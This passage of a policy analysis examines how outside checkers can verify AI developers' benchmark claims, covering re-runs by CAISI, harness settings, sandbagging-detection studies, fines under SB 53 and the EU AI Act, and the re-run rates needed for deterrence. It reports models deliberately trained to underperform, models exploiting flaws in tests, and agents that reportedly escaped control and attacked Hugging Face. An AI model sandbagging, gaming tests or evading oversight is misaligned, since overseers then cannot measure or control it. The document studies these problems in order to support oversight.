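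This is good evidence against large inflation on GPQA Diamond. It is only weak evidence against small inflation, because only gaps above roughly 4 to 6 points counted as significant. Many outsiders also run this test, so a developer that lied about its score would risk being caught.

A re-run can reproduce a reported score even when a developer's results as a whole overstate the model's capability. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's published results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's broader set of tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

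The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, one point behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, where it was 16 points behind. Re-running a randomly chosen set of DeepSeek's reported results might have found nothing wrong.

CAISI doesn't show that DeepSeek picked its tests to mislead anyone. Developers tend to report the same well-known benchmarks, and their models may be better prepared for them. CAISI also used judgement in choosing its tests, and it is part of a government that sees Chinese AI as competition. But it committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes the comparison more convincing.

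CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). A re-run reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

CAISI could run both models on its own servers, so it knew which version it was testing. With a closed model, the checker usually has to trust the developer about which version it is testing. In the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch's score for o3 was about 10%, well below OpenAI's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said the public version was "a different model", according to BusinessGhana.

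### How much the set-up can change a score

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. Published reports often leave such details out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for GPT-5, most of them from outside organisations, and found that 95% omitted the randomness setting, the limit on answer length, or both.

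Far larger gaps are possible. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised the older moves.

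According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers could fairly use general settings available to every customer if they reported them clearly, but not a harness built for the benchmark. ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, whose best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

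A developer could easily deflate a score without lying. At its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's settings. If this had been a hacking test with a safety threshold of 50%, a developer could have reported the 17.5%, disclosed every setting and passed any re-run that used the same settings.

The scoring rule also affects the result, and it made even more difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol than it had for GPT-5.4. The estimated task length was about 11 hours if METR counted successes that exploited flaws in the tests as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. A re-run that used the developer's scoring rule would confirm whichever figure the developer had chosen.

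### Detecting models that underperform on purpose

The best evidence on deliberately deflated scores comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to score well below their real ability under ordinary test conditions and left the other three honest. It also gave some models harmless quirks to confuse the blue team, which had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

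The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use *probes*, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The table gives the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
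|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model, so the team couldn't detect the sandbagging by reading its answers. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to the harmless quirks, and the team didn't trust them.

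The red team padded Yew, a small, ordinary model, to make it look larger. The investigators expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook its normal failures for deliberate ones. An honest developer could be wrongly accused in the same way if its expensive new model performed worse than expected.

If the checker had penalised every developer whose model the blue team rated above 50%, *d* would have been 0.5 in both phases, while *a* would have been 1 in the first phase and 0.67 in the second. Honest developers would have been penalised more often than dishonest ones, so raising the penalty would have encouraged sandbagging. Five models are far too few to estimate either rate, and the red team chose the honest ones to cause false alarms. In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

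Training worked much better than the other methods. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test. This restored Cedar's full performance. It would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak. Training also improved some honest models, however. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the team kept suspecting it.

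For a safety threshold, however, the checker may not need to know whether a model was sandbagging. It could base the required safeguards on the score after training, which would remove the benefit of a low reported score. This would sometimes overstate the danger, since Oak had been hiding only 13 points of ability on the hacking test. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that such training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate, and that outside testers don't always have the access it requires.

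The study is closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to a model that underperforms on its own, because the red team directly trained the models to underperform. But both sandbagging models started from the same base model, and the red team's training method may have made their abilities unusually easy to restore.

Several papers from 2026 propose improvements to these methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on eleven models that researchers had built to underperform on multiple-choice questions. Adjusting a model's internal activity while it ran brought out hidden abilities as well as training did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a related method that hardly changes the accuracy of a model that is answering honestly, which would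 reduce false alarms if it holds outside the laboratory. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

Methods that need less access look weaker. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six, and three others made no false confessions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) looks for signs of sandbagging by shuffling the order of multiple-choice answers, but cautions against relying on that signal alone.

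### Widening the check

A checker can do more than repeat tests exactly. It could require each developer to file a list of planned tests before running them, and then to report a result for every test on the list. A missing result would be obvious without a re-run, and a developer that hid a test would have to file a false list, which the checker could penalise. A developer might still run the tests privately first and list only those whose results it liked, so the checker should add some tests of its own and commit to them in advance, as CAISI did.

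Full logs would help when a set-up is undisclosed. *Rollout Cards* (2026) discusses two scores for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified that differ by 15.6 points, a gap researchers can investigate because the logs of both runs are public. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared published results for three models with new runs, question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe. On another, one model's published answers were blank and had scored zero. Comparing only total scores could easily have missed the cause in either case.

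Logs can also show whether a model cheated to reach its score, for instance by looking up answers online. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If a model cheats on 10 of 500 tasks, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen logs has a 34% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI therefore uses AI models to read the logs and people to review what the models flag. It started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, then gave them the intended solutions and examples of what to ignore, which reduced false alarms. CAISI also read other testers' logs and found that it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while the other testers had not.

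Weak testing for dangerous capabilities is the hardest gap to close. The checker can use a better harness, a larger budget or some further training of the model, but a higher score doesn't prove that the developer was dishonest, because the developer may only have been less skilled at testing. A penalty would be hard to justify on that evidence alone. Without a penalty, the developer risks losing only what it gained from the weak testing, so the checker would have to test every result that decides whether a model needs safeguards.

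A minimum standard of effort would make some weak testing punishable. It could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with settings at least as strong as those in their own products. A developer that used the weaker harness in the ARC-AGI-3 example would break that standard, and the checker could show this from the reported settings without re-running the test.

Some tests are too demanding for an outsider to repeat. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for this, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response.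 Such a review can reveal that the developer's attempt was weak, whereas a faithful re-run would repeat the weakness without revealing it. It is poor protection against invented data, because the reviewers depend on what the developer shows them. A checker could review the whole method and also re-run a small, randomly chosen part of the test.

Outsiders also need the freedom to publish what they find. OpenAI's contracts require assessors to get its approval before publishing results from unreleased models. METR says that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report didn't change any conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. If a developer can keep a discrepancy private, it loses no customers over it, and *F* shrinks to whatever penalty the contract or the law imposes. A re-run scheme could let the developer remove confidential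 details from the checker's report while guaranteeing that the checker can publish its own score beside the developer's.

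## Penalties and gains today and the re-run rates they imply

The legal part of the penalty *F* varies by jurisdiction. In December 2026, the largest fine for a false safety statement is $1 million per violation in California and 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU maximum is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Fines for false reports

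California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban would probably cover a deflated score on a bioweapons test, but not an inflated score on a coding benchmark.

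The fine applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that blames a discrepancy on its harness may have a legal defence as well as a technical one. Lawmakers added this exemption and cut the maximum fine from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

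Other parts of SB 53 would help a checker. Large developers must summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on catastrophic risks are protected if they report violations to the Attorney General. But the law doesn't require anyone to re-run a test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

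New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Attorney General can seek these fines. The state's Department of Financial Services also has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

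Illinois has the same maximum fines, and only its Attorney General can pursue them. From 2028 it will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must check compliance with the law but might not need to re-run any evaluations to do so.

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for supplying misleading information, even through negligence. The same maximum applies to refusing the Commission access to a model for an evaluation,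 so a developer can't avoid a re-run this way without risking a fine.

The clause on misleading information appears to cover only replies to the Commission's formal requests. To punish a false score in a launch announcement, the Commission would have to show that the score broke another rule of the Act. It could avoid this by formally asking the developer for the score, since the clause would cover the reply.

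General laws against deception also cover benchmark results used in marketing. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The state can also ask a court to make the company surrender its profits from the deception, as it has in a current case described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Surrendering the profits would bring *k*, the share of the gain that an exposed developer keeps, close to 0. The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. A false score that misled a million customers would cost the company $2.5 billion if each customer counted as a violation, but only $2,500 if the announcement counted as a single violation.

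Federal consumer law can be much milder. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. The settlement stopped the claim but included no fine.

US securities law bans material misstatements to investors, who can sue for their losses. In 2024, two investment advisers paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. A developer that used a false evaluation score to sell shares could owe far more, because damages depend on how much investors lost.

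### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 or the EU's Article 101 yet. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the accusation, according to Fortune (2026). Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

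The state sued OpenAI over that attack in November, under the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The alleged conduct is close to misreporting an evaluation, because it concerns the conditions under which OpenAI ran its tests.

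According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. If a court counted each of the other 53 or so as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only about $265,000. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents from investigators (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is true, even a state with subpoena powers may have trouble proving that a report is false.

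EU enforcement has also only just begun. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the rules' first test. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

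A federal bill could raise penalties in the US. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). If these fines applied for each day a false report stood uncorrected, they could reach $7.5 million after 30 days and $91 million after a year.

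### What a false report may be worth

The gain *G* is the weakest of the estimates. No published study seems to put a dollar value on a better benchmark score, so any figure depends on assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

If a better score raised the sales of a company with a turnover of $50 billion by 0.2% for a year, the company would gain $100 million in revenue, though less in profit. A false score could also raise the company's valuation before it sold shares. In a $10 billion funding round, a valuation 1% higher would leave existing shareholders with shares worth about $100 million more. The company would probably keep this gain after the false score was exposed, unless the new investors sued.

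Avoiding a safety obligation could be worth a similar amount. If new safeguards would delay a launch by 100 days, and the model would bring in an extra $1 million a day, a falsely low score on a dangerous-capability test would be worth $100 million. The developer would also avoid or postpone the cost of the safeguards.

### What exposure does to a developer's reputation

The best evidence on lost reputation comes from false financial accounts rather than false test scores. A 2008 study by the economists Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin covered 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for financial misrepresentation. For each dollar of inflated market value, a company lost that dollar when the misrepresentation was exposed, plus another $3.08. Of that $3.08, $2.71 came from lost reputation and $0.36 from expected legal penalties.

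If a developer suffered in the same proportion, *F* would be about three times *G*, and the checker would have to re-run 49% of results at *d* = 0.5. That rate is probably too low, because investors depend on a company's accounts, whereas customers can try a model and may keep using it if it works well. The study also covers only companies that regulators had caught. The Llama 4 dispute is little help in estimating lost sales, because Meta gave the model away.

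### What a re-run costs

Computing costs vary widely between tests. The estimates here assume a price of $10 per million tokens. A test of 200 multiple-choice questions, with 20,000 tokens per answer, would cost $40. A hacking test with 500 attempts would cost $50,000 at 10 million tokens per attempt and $500,000 at 100 million, the two token budgets that the UK's AI Security Institute compared in its hacking tests.

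Staff can cost as much as computing. In the institute's sandbagging study, the blue team had 240 person-hours to examine five models, which would cost $36,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A checker would need less time to repeat a simple benchmark, but perhaps much more to reproduce an undocumented harness. So $100,000 per re-run is more than enough for most results, but too low for the most demanding tests.

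### A $1 million fine

Suppose a false report is worth $100 million to the developer, who forfeits that gain if exposed, and the only further penalty is a $1 million fine. This case and the ones that follow are illustrations. Under the deterrence condition, the probability of exposure *qd* must be at least 100/101, or about 0.99. Partial checking therefore fails, and even re-running every result deters misreporting only if a re-run exposes at least 99% of false reports and the developer keeps no more than 1% of its gain.

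The $10 million maximum in the earlier version of SB 53 would have made little difference, because the required probability would still be 0.91. Lost business could lower the required probability much more. If it cost the developer 2.71 times the gain, as in the study of false accounts, the required re-run rate at *d* = 0.5 would be 54%.

### A fine of 3% of turnover

For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine is $1.5 billion. With the same gain and *d* = 0.5, a re-run rate of 12.5% is enough, provided every exposure leads to the maximum fine.

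If only one exposure in five leads to that fine, the expected penalty falls to $300 million and the required rate rises to 50%. If fewer than one in 15 does, even re-running every evaluation won't deter misreporting. One in five is a guess, but the true chance is probably well below 100%, because the Commission must hear the developer's side and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it. These safeguards also protect honest developers from a $1.5 billion fine after a false alarm.

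A fast-growing developer also faces a lower maximum fine, because the maximum depends on the preceding year's turnover. If turnover had just grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, the maximum would still be $300 million. The required re-run rate would then be 50% even if every exposure led to the maximum fine.

### A deflated score and an earlier launch

Suppose the developer measures a high score on a hacking test but reports a low one, which lets it launch 100 days earlier. If each day is worth $1 million, the gain is again $100 million. This example assumes that the developer altered the number rather than training the model to fail the test, since a re-run on a model trained to fail would reproduce the low score.

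With an expected penalty of $300 million and *d* = 0.5, the checker must re-run 50% of results if it finishes the re-runs before the launch. If it exposes the developer 30 days after the launch, the developer keeps $30 million of its gain and the required rate rises to 54%. If it takes 100 days, the developer keeps the whole gain and the required rate is 67%.

As in the earlier example, delaying re-runs matters more when the penalty is smaller. With an expected penalty of $100 million, no re-run rate is enough to deter misreporting once the model is on sale.

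### Which input matters most

The table gives the re-run rate needed to deter a false report worth $100 million when exposure forfeits the whole gain. The penalties are California's maximum fine, a year of the proposed federal fines, the EU maximum if it follows one in five exposures, and the EU maximum if it follows every exposure.

| Detection power | *F* = $1 million | *F* = $91 million | *F* = $300 million | *F* = $1.5 billion |
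|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1 | none suffices | none suffices | none suffices | 0.63 |
| *d* = 0.2 | none suffices | none suffices | none suffices | 0.31 |
| *d* = 0.5 | none suffices | none suffices | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| *d* = 0.9 | none suffices | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| *d* = 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The required rate depends most on the expected penalty relative to the gain. Moving from the smallest penalty to the largest divides the rate by 16, while raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.9 divides it by nine. The penalty estimate depends heavily on how often exposure leads to a large fine, and there are no past cases that would let us measure this. The gain is just as uncertain. If a false report were worth $1 billion, the required rate at *d* = 0.5 would be 80% even if exposure always led to a $1.5 billion fine.

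A fine based on turnover at least grows with the company, whereas a fixed $1 million fine becomes less useful as developers grow.

A checker can't change the law or the value of a launch, so detection power, *d*, is the most important input under its control. If money is short, the checker should first ensure that *d* is high enough for some re-run rate to deter misreporting.

### Compared with re-running everything

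Suppose a developer reports 40 results a year and each re-run costs $100,000. Re-running everything costs $4 million, compared with $2 million at a rate of 50% and $500,000 at 12.5%. The largest saving, $3.5 million, is 3.5% of the $100 million gained from one successful lie. Given how uncertain the inputs are, saving that money is a poor reason to choose a low rate.

Skilled staff are probably harder to find than money. If each re-run took 240 hours of staff time, re-running all 400 results from ten such developers would require about 53 full-time people. Re-running 12.5% would require about seven. A new checker might therefore have to start by re-running only a sample, even if it could afford the computing to re-run everything.

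Delaying a launch can cost far more than the re-runs. If the checker takes two weeks and each day of delay costs $1 million, an honest developer loses $14 million. Sampling does little to reduce this cost. Suppose three results decide whether a model needs safeguards, and the checker re-runs each with a probability of 50%. It will re-run at least one seven times in eight, and with enough staff it can re-run all three in the time it takes to re-run one. The checker should therefore re-run every result that decides whether a model needs safeguards, and sample the rest. It can also shorten the delay by starting while the developer is still preparing the launch.

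### Developers that believe they are in a decisive race

Some developers may believe that the first company to build much more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Such a developer might consider any fine worth paying.

Fines can fail even if the developer isn't certain of this. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion, and launching three months early raises the developer's chance of winning by one percentage point. A false report that allows the early launch is then worth $10 billion. Even if exposure always brings a $1.5 billion fine and forfeits the gain, the probability of exposure must be at least 0.87 to deter a false report, so no re-run rate is enough at *d* = 0.5. If the early launch raises the chance of winning by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the gain is $100 million and a re-run rate of 12.5% is enough.

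The objection is therefore correct about existing fines if a developer thinks a few months could plausibly decide the race. Larger fines would help only to a limited extent, because a company can't pay more than it has and a winner could pay from its winnings.

Blocking a release can work better because it takes away the time the developer hoped to gain by lying. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Suppose a false report gains a developer three months, and exposure takes back those months and blocks the release for another 12. The probability of exposure must then be at least 3/15, or 0.20, however much a month is worth. At *d* = 0.5, the checker has to re-run 40% of results.

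This calculation assumes that the government enforces the block. A government that also believes in the race may be reluctant to hold back its leading company, especially if a foreign rival is close behind. If it enforces only one block in four, and the developer otherwise loses nothing, the probability of exposure must be at least 0.80, which no re-run rate can achieve at *d* = 0.5. The result is the same if the block is certain but covers only a quarter of the developer's market, as a block limited to the EU might.

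A block on release also doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally, for instance to help build the next one. If internal use accounts for half the value of both the three months gained and the 12 months blocked, the required re-run rate doubles from 40% to 80%. For a developer in a race, the block would therefore have to cover internal use too. Internal use would be hard to monitor, although SB 53 already makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from it.

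A legislature could make enforcement easier by requiring a successful re-run before every release. No model could then go on sale until the checker had approved it, so the government would not have to decide whether to block a particular company. False reports would still need a penalty, since half of them would pass at *d* = 0.5. In this example, making a developer caught misreporting wait three months longer than an honest one would be just enough to deter it.
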